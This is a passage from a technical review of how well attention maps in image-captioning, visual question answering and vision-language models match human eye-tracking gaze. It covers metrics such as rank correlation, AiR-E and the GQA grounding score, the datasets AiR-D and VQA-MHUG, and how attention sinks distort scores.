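The decoder mattered most, accounting for 43 percent of the variance in alignment, while the encoder accounted for 9 percent. Models with an LSTM decoder reached 81 to 89 percent of the human ceiling in rank correlation, and models with a transformer decoder reached 47 to 74 percent. With either decoder, the CNN encoder did better than the ViT. The transformers scored lower even though Christian and colleagues picked the one head out of 32 that best matched human gaze, while an LSTM model has only one map. However, the transformer decoders were also larger and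 deeper, so the attention mechanism itself may not be the cause.

The best model's correlation with people describing a scene was 0.222, which is 89 percent of the ceiling, but the ceiling was only 0.248. It was also low in the social task, at 0.272. Squaring the model's correlation shows that one set of ranks accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The best VQA model in the study by Das and colleagues had a higher correlation with people, 0.264, but that was just 42 percent of a ceiling of 0.623. The percentages compare a model with another person under the same conditions, so they can't be used to rank models from different studies.

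The decoder's importance is also specific to predicting gaze. Christian and colleagues used the same attention maps to predict brain activity in existing fMRI scans of eight people. The encoder affected how well the maps did this, but the decoder had no overall effect. Of the four brain regions tested, the predictions were worst for the parietal cortex, although researchers often associate that region with directing attention. Participants had to keep their eyes on the center of each picture and say whether they had seen it before, which may explain the mismatch.

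### Nearly uniform maps

The LSTM models matched people's ranking of places in the picture, but did not concentrate on a few of them as strongly as people do. On an entropy scale from 0 (all the weight in one cell) to 1 (a uniform map), the LSTM models scored 0.999 and the transformers scored between 0.855 and 0.946. People scored 0.552 in the social task and 0.617 when describing pictures, which is equivalent to spreading the weight evenly over 18 and 26 of the 196 cells, respectively.

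Christian and colleagues did not calculate attention correctness, but the entropy of these LSTM maps suggests that they would score very close to the uniform baseline. A map with an entropy of 0.999 can score at most about 0.07 for an object that fills 5 percent of the picture, and at most 0.24 for one that fills 20 percent. So the models that came closest to people on rank correlation would appear barely selective when scored on attention mass.

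This inference applies only to maps averaged over a whole caption. Suppose an object fills 20 percent of the picture and the caption has ten words. If nine words have uniform maps and the tenth puts 60 percent of its weight on the object, the average weight on the object is 24 percent, which is within the limit. The model could therefore attend quite sharply to a dog for the word "dog" and still have a nearly uniform average.

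Training may even have encouraged this. The penalty that Xu and colleagues introduced pushes every cell toward the same total weight over the caption, and equal totals would make the average uniform. Christian and colleagues do not say whether they used this penalty. He and colleagues also averaged over words, so their soft attention maps may have been just as flat, and NSS would not have revealed it.

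The LSTM maps also changed little with the task. For the same picture, the rank correlation between the map for describing and the map for the social task was about 0.75 for an LSTM and about 0.35 for a transformer. For people, it was 0.66, based on group averages. The LSTMs therefore adapted to the task less than people did, and the transformers adapted more. A map that hardly depends on the task can still match gaze well if much of where people look doesn't depend on the task either.

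### Removing the center

The center prior, which ignores the picture, reached 94 percent of the ceiling for describing, more than any of the four trained models. Christian and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations that control for the center prior. They recalculated the ceiling in the same way, and it fell to 0.237 and 0.203.

The table gives percentages of the ceiling before and after this correction. Besides GBVS, it includes two other measures of visual contrast: spectral residual, which marks places where the detail is unusual for a photograph, and edge energy, which marks strong edges. Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B are large pretrained image-and-text models, and the table includes one chosen head from each.

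| | Social task | Social task, center removed | Describing | Describing, center removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89 | 68 | 89 | 54 |
| ViT and LSTM | 81 | 66 | 83 | 63 |
| CNN and transformer | 74 | 54 | 60 | 48 |
| ViT and transformer | 57 | 52 | 47 | 36 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 54 | 66 | 32 |
| Center prior | 74 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| Mask over every person | 98 | 92 | 80 | 72 |
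| GBVS | 76 | 20 | 92 | 21 |
| Spectral residual | 68 | 60 | 77 | 72 |
| Edge energy | 67 | 53 | 80 | 66 |

All four trained models still match gaze better than chance after the correction, so they respond to something in the individual picture. But for describing, the correction reduces the CNN and LSTM model's lead over the CNN and transformer model from 29 points to 6, which is no longer statistically significant. The other three comparisons between decoders remain significant.

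The correction also changes which baseline is hardest to beat. GBVS falls from 92 percent to 21 because its maps are almost the same as the center prior (a correlation of 0.93). Spectral residual and edge energy lose much less, and for describing they score higher than all four trained models. Part of their lead comes from blurring, since Christian and colleagues used the best amount of blur for these baselines, while the table shows the trained models without any. Even so, when describers look away from the center, a formula that finds edges predicts where they look about as well as a network trained on hundreds of thousands of captions.

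Without the correction, the CNN and LSTM beat all three saliency models in the social task and tied with GBVS in the description task, whereas soft attention lost clearly to SalGAN in the study by He and colleagues. These results are compatible because SalGAN learned from human gaze and the saliency models that Christian and colleagues tested did not.

Molmo does best after the correction in both tasks, apart from the mask over people in the social task. Its maps also resemble edge maps more than any other model's maps do. Edges alone predict gaze well, so Molmo's high score is weak evidence that it attends to what it is describing.

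For *VISTA*, Harshit and Tasdizen (2024) recorded people describing pictures and kept the 508 recordings in which gaze and words lined up best. They then scored nine models' maps for pieces of text against the gaze data. The best maps came from a model that outlines whatever a phrase names, with a Pearson correlation of 0.31 and an AUC of 0.67. They didn't adjust for center bias because they saw none on inspecting the data, but scoring a center prior would have been a stronger check. The dataset has only one viewer per picture, so it can't be used to calculate a human ceiling.

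### Blur and five other scores

Researchers blur gaze maps, so a model may score higher just because its attention is smoother. Christian and colleagues blurred every model's maps by eleven amounts, chose the best amount for each model on one set of pictures, and then scored the model on another set. Blurring raised every model's score by 3.5 to 14.4 points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

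| | Social task, best blur | Describing, best blur |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| ViT and LSTM | 90.4 | 91.7 |
| CNN and transformer | 85.2 | 74.7 |
| ViT and transformer | 63.0 | 53.9 |

The encoders' effect is less consistent than the order suggests. With an LSTM decoder, blurring cuts the CNN's lead over the ViT from 6–8 points to 1–2, so most of that lead came from smoothness. With a transformer decoder, the CNN remains more than 20 points ahead in both tasks.

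Christian and colleagues also repeated the comparison using Pearson correlation, histogram intersection, NSS, AUC and shuffled AUC. The LSTM beat the transformer on every score for each encoder and task, in 20 comparisons altogether. So the result does not depend on the peculiarities of rank correlation, such as its sensitivity to the order of places that nobody looked at.

The result may still depend on the fact that none of the scores penalizes a flat map much. Histogram intersection does respond to sharpness, but it penalizes a map heavily for missing places where people looked, and a nearly uniform map misses none of them. Scoring the attention mass inside the regions that people described would have tested the LSTM models where they are weakest, and the transformers, which have sharper maps, might well have won.

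## Eye tracking of people answering questions about images

A question usually concerns a few things in a picture, so researchers can list the regions a model should attend to before looking at its attention maps. Hudson and Manning (2019) included such lists in *GQA*, a benchmark of 22 million questions about 113,000 photographs that has no gaze data. Later researchers tracked people's eyes as they answered questions, which let them compare models with people doing the same task.

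### The GQA grounding score

A program wrote the GQA questions from annotations that list each photograph's objects, with each object's box, attributes (such as "red") and relations to other objects (such as "on top of"). Each question therefore comes with the boxes of the objects it refers to. The grounding score applies attention correctness to questions instead of phrases. Under the definition Stanford publishes with the dataset, a question's score is the sum of the model's attention over the regions the question refers to. The benchmark reports the average over all questions as a percentage.

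Hudson and Manning report grounding scores for two models.

| Model | Grounding score | Answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BottomUp | 78.47 | 49.74 |
| MAC | 82.24 | 54.06 |

BottomUp won the 2017 VQA Challenge, and MAC attends to the picture in several steps. Both use object-based attention, in which a separate network proposes boxes that probably contain objects and the model spreads its attention over those boxes. When Hudson and Manning used a regular grid of image features instead, the grounding score was only about 43. They conclude that object boxes let the models focus on more relevant regions.

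Hudson and Manning don't report what uniform attention would score, so it is hard to tell how good any of these scores is. If the regions fill 20 percent of the picture on average, MAC achieves 0.78 of the possible gain over uniform attention. If uniform attention would score about the same as the grid, 43, MAC achieves 0.69 of the possible gain.

The baseline score, which a uniform attention map gets, can be higher than the share of the picture that the boxes cover. Hugging Face's *Evaluation code for GQA*, a public copy of the benchmark's script, collects the boxes for the objects in the question and then for the objects in the full-sentence answer. It adds up the attention in each box separately, so attention counts more than once where boxes overlap or where the same object appears in both lists. Suppose an apple fills 10 percent of a picture and lies inside the box of a table that fills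 40 percent. The question is "Is the apple on the table red?" and the full answer is "Yes, the apple is red." A uniform map then scores 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, although the boxes together cover only 40 percent of the picture. A map with all its weight on the apple scores 3.

The published scores may not have this problem. Both are for object-based models, and the public copy of the script would stop with an error on object-based attention because it uses a variable before defining it. Hudson and Manning must therefore have used different code, which may have handled overlaps differently.

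Object-based attention also needs a different uniform baseline. A model that ignored the question and weighted every proposed box equally would still put most of its attention on objects, because the boxes are mostly around objects. Its grounding score would probably be higher than the regions' share of the picture.

### A question as a sequence of operations

The grounding score gives a model the same credit for attending to anything the question mentions. When asked "What color is the apple on the white table?", a model could get a high score by attending only to the table. *AiR* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) instead scored attention separately for each step needed to reach the answer.

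They started from the short programs that accompany the GQA questions and reduced the programs' 127 types of operation to eight. The question about the apple has four steps.

| Step | What it does | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Select: table | Finds objects of one kind | Every table |
| Filter: white | Keeps those with an attribute | The white table |
| Relate: apple, on | Connects objects through a relation | The white table and every apple |
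| Query: color | Reads off an attribute | The apple |

The other four operations are "verify", which checks whether an object has a given attribute, "compare", which compares an attribute of several objects, and the logical operations "and" and "or". "Verify", like "query", takes its regions from the previous step, while "compare", "and" and "or" combine the regions of several earlier steps.

Some questions are about objects that aren't in the picture, such as "Is there a red bottle on top of the table?" when there is no bottle. In these cases, Chen and colleagues use the 20 objects in the picture that most often appear alongside the missing one in other pictures. This is a reasonable guess at where someone would search, but much less precise than a box around a real object.

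### AiR-E and attention mass

AiR-E, the score for a single box, is NSS with the pixels inside the box in place of the points people fixated:

AiR-E(*B*) = average of (*A*(*x*) − μ) / σ over all pixels *x* in *B*

Here *A* is the attention map, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation. For "select", "filter", "query", "verify" and "or", the step's score is the highest among its boxes, because attending to one suitable object is enough. For "relate", "compare" and "and", which involve several groups of objects, Chen and colleagues score each group and take the mean.

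AiR-E can be written in terms of attention correctness:

AiR-E = (attention correctness / uniform baseline − 1) ÷ (σ/μ)

The part in brackets is 0 when the box's share of the attention equals its share of the area, so large boxes no longer raise the score automatically. Dividing by σ/μ makes the score also depend on the rest of the map. In the following example, the picture has 100 cells and the box covers four of them.

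| Map | Attention correctness | AiR-E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 in the box, the rest spread evenly | 0.40 | 4.90 |
| 0.40 in the box, the rest on another object of the same size | 0.40 | 2.60 |
| Almost uniform, with slightly more weight in the box | 0.044 | 4.90 |

AiR-E penalizes the map that concentrates on a second object, while attention correctness does not. This suits Chen and colleagues' aim of detecting attention to conspicuous things that lead to wrong answers. As with NSS, however, adding uniform weight to a map doesn't change its AiR-E score, so the almost uniform map gets the highest possible score.

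The highest possible AiR-E score also falls as the box grows, as it does for NSS, so scores from a dataset of small objects can't be compared with those from a dataset of large ones.

Taking the highest score among several boxes raises the result, as it did when Liu and colleagues took the best word in a phrase. The effect could be large when an object is absent, because a map can match any of up to 20 substitutes.

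### AiR-D: gaze with right and wrong answers

Chen and colleagues collected the AiR-D gaze data for 1,422 questions about 987 GQA photographs. They chose questions whose relevant objects together covered at most 4 percent of the picture. One of the researchers then removed questions that were ambiguous or had more than one correct answer. The remaining questions require people to search the picture, so they are harder than typical GQA questions.

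Twenty people answered the questions while wearing a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker. They read the question for as long as they liked, looked at the picture for three seconds, then saw the question again and answered it. So they knew what to look for when the picture appeared, which people in a free-viewing study don't. They also didn't know the answer in advance, whereas the people who sharpened pictures for VQA-HAT did.

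About 78 percent of the answers were correct. For 934 questions, some people answered correctly and others did not, so Chen and colleagues made separate gaze maps for right and wrong answers. They compared these maps with four kinds of attention in a model called UpDown, which Hudson and Manning call BottomUp. The model attended to either object boxes or a grid, and computed the weights with either soft attention or the transformer's method. The table leaves out the transformer versions, which had similar scores.

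| Operation | People, correct | People, wrong | Object-based attention | Grid-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4.17 | 2.03 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| Relate | 3.58 | 2.38 | 2.24 | 0.31 |
| Verify | 3.58 | 2.51 | 2.09 | 0.14 |
| Select | 2.95 | 1.98 | 1.59 | 0.15 |
| Filter | 2.93 | 1.76 | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| Compare | 2.72 | 1.86 | 1.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 2.53 | 1.36 | 1.86 | 0.41 |
| And | 2.26 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 0.00 |

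People who answered correctly score highest on every operation. For "query", object-based attention scores 3.24 with soft attention and 3.04 with the transformer's method, both well above the 2.03 for people who answered wrongly. Grid-based attention scores about 0.7 with either method and is close to 0 for most other operations, so the relevant boxes received little more weight than the rest of the picture.

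The difference in AiR-E between right and wrong answers probably overstates how differently people looked. Most answers were correct, so the map for wrong answers usually combines fewer people. Such a map is less smooth, which raises σ and lowers AiR-E even if the same share of fixations falls in the box. The two columns also cover different questions. The column for wrong answers includes only questions that someone got wrong, and those are harder.

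In their extended study, Chen and colleagues compared people answering the same question and found a smaller difference. The AUC was 0.895 between people who both answered correctly, 0.864 between people who both answered wrongly, and 0.872 between people who answered differently. People who get the answer right look at more similar places, but people who get it wrong still look at many of the same ones.

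### Why object-based attention scores higher

Object-based attention has a large advantage over grid attention, but not all of it comes from choosing the right object. A model that weighted every proposed box equally would score above 0 wherever the boxes cluster around the annotated objects. Chen and colleagues don't report a score for such a model.

The network that proposes the boxes may also have had an unfair advantage, because it may have been trained on annotated boxes for the test pictures. AiR-D uses GQA's validation pictures. Stanford warns that widely used object features can give "false" scores on those pictures, because the network that produces the features was trained on all of Visual Genome, the collection from which GQA took its pictures' annotations. Chen and colleagues took their object features from the work that introduced UpDown, and that work appears to be the source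 of the features Stanford warns about.

The grid's coarseness does not explain its low scores, because the grid-based models could have scored far higher than 0.7 by attending to the right places. GQA's script uses a 7×7 grid by default, so each cell covers 2 percent of the picture and a small object may fill less than one cell. Even so, a map with all its weight on the right cell would have an AiR-E of 6.9 for an object inside that cell.

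This result also makes the GQA grounding score of 43 for grid features look less impressive. If grid-based attention hardly favors the relevant objects, most of that score may come from the size of the boxes. The evidence is indirect, because the AiR-D objects are much smaller than those in many GQA questions and may be harder for the model to find.

### Attention and accuracy

Chen and colleagues also tested whether questions with higher AiR-E were more likely to get correct answers. For people, the Pearson correlation ranged from 0.05 for "filter" to 0.33 for "compare". For UpDown's object-based soft attention, it ranged from −0.02 for "filter" to 0.33 for "query". The grid-based correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.27. Even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only 11 percent of the variation in accuracy.

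The correlations also vary between models. For "compare" questions, the correlation for object-based soft attention was 0.22 in UpDown, but −0.10 in MFB and −0.03 in MUTAN. The correlation for "query" questions is more consistent, at 0.33 for UpDown and 0.37 for MFB. This makes sense because "query" questions ask for an attribute of a particular object, and a model that misses the object has few other ways to find the answer.

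"Query" had the highest AiR-E of any operation for both people and models, but UpDown's object-based version answered only 29 percent of "query" questions correctly, compared with 81 percent for "or". Chen and colleagues suggest that the model attends to the right object but fails to recognize it. Another likely reason is that "query" questions are open and so harder to guess, while most of the other operations lead to yes-or-no questions. Hudson and Manning found that a model without the picture answered 62 percent of logical questions and 66 percent of verification questions correctly, but only 23 percent of "query" questions.

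In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues replaced UpDown's attention with other maps and left the rest of the model unchanged. Random maps lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, while maps built from the annotated regions raised it by 8.0. Attention therefore affects the answers, but the model kept most of its accuracy even with random attention.

Some of the model's errors show why. It could answer that a bowl was not made of paper without attending to the bowl, because paper bowls are rare. For another question, it attended to the wrong boys but still gave the right answer, because they weren't wearing glasses either. It also attended to a policeman but failed to recognize him.

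### The order in which people and models look

A single gaze map combines everything a person looked at during the three seconds. Chen and colleagues also mapped each second separately and compared the maps of people answering two different questions about the same picture. The rank correlation fell from 0.678 in the first second to 0.536 in the second and 0.439 in the third. People first look at much the same things whatever the question, then look at what they need to answer it.

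Center bias follows the same pattern, with the Pearson correlation between gaze and a center map falling from 0.47 in the first second to 0.15 afterwards. Some of the early bias comes from the experiment, because people were already looking at the middle when the picture appeared. Discarding the first second of gaze would reduce center bias and give a study a better chance of showing how the question affects attention.

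People also looked at the regions for each step of the question in order. Between one and two seconds in, they looked more at the regions for the early steps. During the third second, people who went on to answer correctly moved to the regions for the later steps, while the AiR-E of those who answered wrongly fell. Models that attend several times instead attended most to the regions for the third or fourth step from the start and gave little attention to those for earlier steps.

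This difference from people isn't necessarily a fault. People have to find the table before they can check what is on it, whereas a model's representation of the apple may already include information about the table. Chen and colleagues later improved models' accuracy by training them to attend in the same order as people.

Chen and colleagues compared six pairs of models and found that the attention maps in every pair were more alike when both models answered wrongly than when both answered correctly. For example, the rank correlation between UpDown and MUTAN with soft attention was 0.698 when both were wrong and 0.610 when both were right. Chen and colleagues infer that the same conspicuous objects distract different models. People's attention, by contrast, was more alike when they answered correctly.

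### VQA-MHUG: gaze on the picture and the question

A model that answers questions about images attends to both the words of the question and the picture. For VQA-MHUG, Sood and colleagues recorded where 49 participants looked in both while answering 3,990 questions from the VQA validation set. The researchers chose questions that were hard for models but easy for people, and balanced them across 12 types, such as counting, color and reading text in the picture. Three people answered each question.

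Each participant read the question on one screen and saw the picture on the next, with no time limit on either. The eye tracker took 2,000 samples a second, and the lines of text were far enough apart to show which word a person was looking at. Sood and colleagues averaged the three people's maps for each question and compared them with the attention of five models that won or came second in the VQA Challenge between 2017 and 2020. They trained each model twelve times and used the nine most accurate versions, which shows how much the scores vary when only the random starting point changes.

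They used rank correlation and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) to compare the maps. JSD averages the two maps, measures the KL divergence of each map from that average, and takes the mean of the two divergences. It is 0 for identical maps. Unlike KL divergence, it can't become infinite when a model gives no weight to a place where people looked.

| Model | Answers correct (%) | Picture: rank correlation | Picture: JSD | Question: rank correlation | Question: JSD |
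|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid | 70.24 | 0.509 | 0.537 | −0.059 | 0.402 |
| MCAN, object boxes | 67.24 | 0.602 | 0.467 | −0.042 | 0.398 |
| Pythia | 66.00 | 0.584 | 0.479 | 0.251 | 0.337 |
| BAN | 65.91 | 0.582 | 0.469 | −0.132 | 0.398 |
| MFB | 65.06 | 0.530 | 0.523 | 0.225 | 0.352 |

Among the four models that attend to object boxes, the more accurate ones have higher rank correlations with gaze on the picture. But the grid version of MCAN is the most accurate of the five models and has the lowest correlation. The trend that Das and colleagues suggested from two models therefore doesn't hold across kinds of image features.

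For pictures, a synthetic center map had a correlation of 0.473 with the same gaze data, and people had a correlation of 0.769 with one another. The best model reached 78 percent of that human ceiling, and the center map reached 62 percent. This comparison may favor the models, because they were scored against the average gaze of three people, while the center-map and human correlations appear to use individuals' gaze maps, which are noisier. Sood and colleagues did not calculate partial correlations, so it is unclear how much of the models' agreement with people comes from a shared focus on the center.

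Sood and colleagues don't report how well people's reading patterns agree, so there is no human ceiling for the words of the question. Three of the five models have slightly negative average correlations, so they tend to give more weight to words that people look at less. The correlations vary a lot from question to question. VQA questions are about six words long, according to Hudson and Manning, and the rank correlation between two random orderings of six words has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the correlation for a single question contains little information.

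The way Sood and colleagues extracted attention from MCAN may also lower its score. MCAN is a transformer, and they used the weights from its last step, after several layers had mixed information between the words. By then, the position of "the" may carry information about "bananas", so weight on that position doesn't mean that "the" itself is important to the model's answer.

### Does human-like reading predict correct answers?

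Sood and colleagues tested whether a model does better on the questions where its attention resembles a person's, which averages over a whole dataset can't show. They used ordinal logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of reaching a higher score changes with several predictors. The score was the standard VQA score, which rises with the number of annotators who gave the same answer as the model. The predictors were the rank correlations for the question's words and for the picture, and their interaction.

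The table gives the *t*-values, which are the estimated effects divided by their standard errors. An asterisk marks the results that Sood and colleagues report as significant at the 5 percent level.

| Predictor | MCAN, grid | MCAN, object boxes | Pythia | BAN | MFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | −4.60* | −5.50* | −2.83* | −2.20* | −3.32* |
| Picture | −8.32* | 0.21 | −1.83* | −3.62* | −0.05 |
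| Interaction | −8.33* | 0.05 | −1.81* | 0.53 | −0.21 |

A negative value here means that the model is less likely to answer correctly when its attention is less human-like. This is the reverse of the usual meaning, because Sood and colleagues define the values in terms of a decrease in correlation. On this reading, agreement with people on the question's words predicts correct answers for all five models, while agreement on the picture does so for only three.

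The effect of the words is consistent but small. Sood and colleagues report no effect sizes, but we can estimate them roughly from the *t*-values. If each of the roughly 3,900 questions counts once, a *t*-value of 5.50 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, and one of 2.20 to about 0.04. The largest effect for the picture, with the grid version of MCAN, corresponds to about 0.13. Pythia's results for the picture and the interaction are significant only in a one-sided test.

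The interaction also makes some of these results harder to interpret. In a regression with an interaction, the coefficient for the question's words gives their effect when the picture correlation is zero, unless the researchers first center the predictors. Sood and colleagues don't mention centering them, and the picture correlation was typically between 0.5 and 0.6. This matters most for the grid version of MCAN, where the interaction is strong. It makes little difference for the object-box version, which also has the strongest result for words.

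Sood and colleagues conclude that making models read more like people would improve their answers. The regression doesn't establish that, because the type of question could affect both a model's accuracy and how closely its attention matches people's. For example, a short question about color may be easy to answer and have one obvious word for people and models to attend to. Including the length and type of each question in the regression would have tested this. In *Multimodal Integration of Human-Like Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Sood (2023) later added human-like attention on both text and pictures to MCAN.

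### Attention over words and reading gaze

Other studies compare models with people who are only reading. In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) recorded the gaze of 23 people as they read 32 movie plots and answered multiple-choice questions about them. They compared this gaze with the attention of LSTMs, convolutional networks (CNNs) and XLNet, a pretrained transformer. They used the nine best versions of each, then correlated the KL divergence between human and model attention on each plot with the number of versions that answered correctly.

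| Models | Answers correct (%) | Correlation of divergence with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.37 | −0.73 |
| CNN | 82.58 | −0.72 |
| XLNet | 91.00 | −0.16 (not significant) |

A lower divergence means more similar attention, so the LSTMs and CNNs did better on plots where their attention was closer to people's. XLNet was the most accurate but showed no such relationship, and its attention was less human-like than the LSTMs'. The researchers conclude that human-like attention does not guarantee the best performance.

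That conclusion is sound, but the difference between the correlations is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose 16 plots on which most LSTMs and CNNs had failed and 16 on which most had succeeded. Leaving out the plots in between tends to increase a correlation. They also recorded eye movements for the two groups of plots in separate sessions, the second with five new participants, so differences between readers could have affected the results. XLNet had the opposite problem, because its nine versions answered nearly everything correctly, which left almost no variation in accuracy for its attention to correlate with.

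The method of extracting attention can matter more than the choice of model. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) used the gaze of 12 people who read movie reviews to judge their sentiment and Wikipedia sentences to find relations between things such as people and places. The average attention of the heads in the last layer of BERT, a widely used transformer, had little or no correlation with reading time.

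They then used attention flow, which treats the weights between successive layers as a network of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each word through all the layers. The correlations rose to about 0.6 for the reviews and 0.4 to 0.6 for the Wikipedia sentences. Training BERT further on either task made no significant difference, so the similarity to human reading seems to come more from general patterns of language than from the task.

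A simple baseline supports this. People look longer at rare words, and for the movie reviews, ranking words by rarity alone predicted reading time better than attention flow did. Word rarity is a baseline for text as the center map is for pictures, but Sood and colleagues did not include it in their VQA-MHUG analysis. Models and people could agree on the words of a question partly because both give less weight to common words like "is" and "the".

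Brandl and colleagues also fed words to a trained BERT from most to least important and measured how quickly it reached the correct answer. For the Wikipedia sentences, ordering the words by human gaze worked better than ordering them by BERT's own attention flow. People had looked at words that BERT needed, but attention flow ranked those words lower, so an attention map can resemble human reading and still be a poor guide to what the model depends on.

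### Different gaze, different valid answers

All these comparisons average several people's gaze into one map, which assumes that they were looking for the same thing. Hindennach, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Explaining Disagreement in Visual Question Answering Using Eye Tracking*, examined cases in VQA-MHUG where people were looking for different things. Participants gave different answers to 2,119 of the 3,990 questions, even though Sood and colleagues had selected questions on which earlier annotators agreed. Many of these differences were trivial, such as spelling mistakes or synonyms.

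Hindennach and colleagues inspected the 702 questions that received three different answers. For 45 of these, at least two people gave valid answers after looking at different parts of the picture. Asked about a man's profession, one person looked at his white collar and answered "priest", while another looked at a drum behind him and answered "drummer". Asked about the flavor of a dessert, one looked at the sprinkles and said "chocolate", and another looked at the fruit and said "strawberry".

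These 45 cases are only 6 percent of the questions inspected. The true number in the dataset is probably higher, because two people can also disagree for this reason when the third agrees with one of them. But Hindennach and colleagues knew the answers when they judged the maps, which makes it easier to see a connection. Asking other people to match the maps to the answers without knowing who gave which would be a stronger test.

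They also tried to find such cases automatically with four measures of similarity. The first was the Pearson correlation between two people's maps. The second compared how people divided their fixations among the objects in the picture, the third how they divided their viewing time, and the fourth the order in which they looked at the objects. Pearson correlation missed a small but important difference when one person looked at a child in the background, and exaggerated an unimportant one when two people looked at different parts of the same zebra. The object-based measures handled both cases but failed when the relevant thing, such as the drum, had no annotation. None of the four could separate disagreements caused by gaze from other disagreements.

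For these questions, an average gaze map is a poor standard for a model. Suppose one person looks only at the sprinkles and another only at the strawberries. The average map puts half its weight on each, although nobody looked at the dessert that way. A model that attends only to the strawberries and answers "strawberry" has a histogram intersection of 0.5 with the average map, while a model that divides its attention evenly scores 1. Comparing the model with each person separately and keeping the best match would avoid this, but would raise every model's score. It would be fairer to compare the model only with people who gave the same answer.

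## Large vision-language models: which attention map to score

Averaging the maps from a model's attention heads can produce a map that matches none of them, just as averaging different people's gaze maps can. The attention correctness of a large vision-language model therefore depends on which of its hundreds of heads researchers score.

A large vision-language model converts an image into tokens, which usually correspond to patches, and puts them in one sequence with the text tokens of its instructions, the question and the answer so far. Besides choosing heads, researchers have to choose which text token's attention to use and decide how to handle the attention weight on text tokens.

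### How an attention sink changes the score

Some image tokens attract heavy attention whatever the text is about. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, call them visual attention sinks. In one of their pictures, the model attended to the same irrelevant patches for "knife" as for "cup".

As an example, suppose a picture has 20 patches and a dog covers four of them. When the model writes "dog", one head distributes its attention like this:

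| Where the weight goes | Weight |
|---|---|
| Text tokens | 0.60 |
| The dog (4 patches) | 0.12 |
| A sink in the sky (1 patch) | 0.20 |
| The rest of the picture (15 patches) | 0.08 |

The head's attention correctness could be 0.12, 0.30 or 0.60, depending on which weights the score includes. The last column gives the share of the possible gain over uniform attention.

| Weights that count | Attention correctness | Uniform baseline | Share of possible gain |
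|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Image tokens, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Image tokens without the sink, rescaled | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

Rescaling over the image tokens only removes the effect of the text. It raises the score and the baseline by the same factor, so the share of the possible gain stays the same. Removing the sink does change that share, because the sink held half of the weight on the image.

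A sink can also raise the score. If the dog's box had included the sink, the score over image tokens would be 0.80, and removing the sink would lower it to 0.60.

The same sink affects other scores differently. Removing it raises the AUC for the dog's patches only from 0.94 to 1, because the sink is one of 16 patches outside the dog. NSS rises from 0.24 to 1.94, the highest possible value, because one extreme weight had inflated the map's standard deviation. Rank correlation barely changes, because moving one of *n* cells from last place to first lowers it by at most 6/(*n* + 1), which is 0.03 on a 14×14 grid. A study can therefore ignore a few sinks if it uses rank correlation, but not if it uses attention mass or NSS.

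### Recognizing sinks

Kang and colleagues recognize sinks by how the model represents them, without using their positions. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the same few entries are very large in every sink. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, these are entries 1415 and 2533. They are also very large in the marker that opens the text, which is a well-known sink in language models. Kang and colleagues divide these entries by the root mean square of the whole list and count a token as a sink if the result is at least 20. Sinks appear in the early layers and persist to the last.

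Researchers need a way to choose which heavily weighted patches to discard without using the annotated region, because discarding all those outside the box would raise any model's score.

Removing sinks also makes sense only if they contribute little to the model's output. To test this, Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, and the model's performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens lowered it significantly. A token's effect on the output depends on both its attention weight and the value vector that the weight multiplies, and the sinks contributed much less than other image tokens despite their high weights.

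Sinks fall in the background somewhat more often than image tokens in general. On Pascal-VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, 90.5 percent of sinks lay in the background, compared with 82.9 percent of all image tokens. On COCO the figures were 93.7 and 90.5 percent. A sink was therefore a little over half as likely as the average token to lie on an object in Pascal-VOC, and about two thirds as likely in COCO. Sinks will usually lower attention correctness, but in some pictures they will raise it.

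Kang and colleagues also changed the model's attention directly, by moving 60 percent of the weight on sinks to the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. In the example, suppose 0.50 of the text weight lies on the opening marker. The change then moves a total of 0.42 from the two sinks, which raises the dog's weight from 0.12 to 0.37 and its share of the attention on the picture from 0.30 to 0.53. If the sink in the picture is left out, the dog's share is still 0.60, because the weight of every other patch grew by the same factor.

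Unlike rescaling a map before scoring it, this changes what the next layer receives. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the GQA benchmark from 62.0 to 63.5 percent, but on VQAv2 only from 78.5 to 78.6 percent. When Kang and colleagues applied it to every head, the model scored zero on all three benchmarks tested. They therefore restricted it to heads that put at least 20 percent of their attention on the image and most of that on tokens other than sinks. Some of the excluded heads evidently need their sinks, even though the sinks carry little content.

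### Comparing a question with a generic prompt

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, reduce the effect of sinks without identifying them. They record the model's attention once for a question and once for an instruction to describe the picture in general, then divide the first map by the second, patch by patch, to get relative attention. A sink gets about the same weight both times, so its relative attention is close to 1.

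Suppose the head in the example gives the dog 0.04, the sink 0.20 and the other patches 0.16 with the generic instruction. Relative attention is then 3 for each dog patch, 1 for the sink and 0.5 for each of the other patches. The dog now has 59 percent of the total, and the sink has 5 percent instead of half. Division also removes any center bias that the two prompts share. However, it can exaggerate tiny weights. A patch whose weight rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005 gets a relative attention of 5, more than any dog patch.

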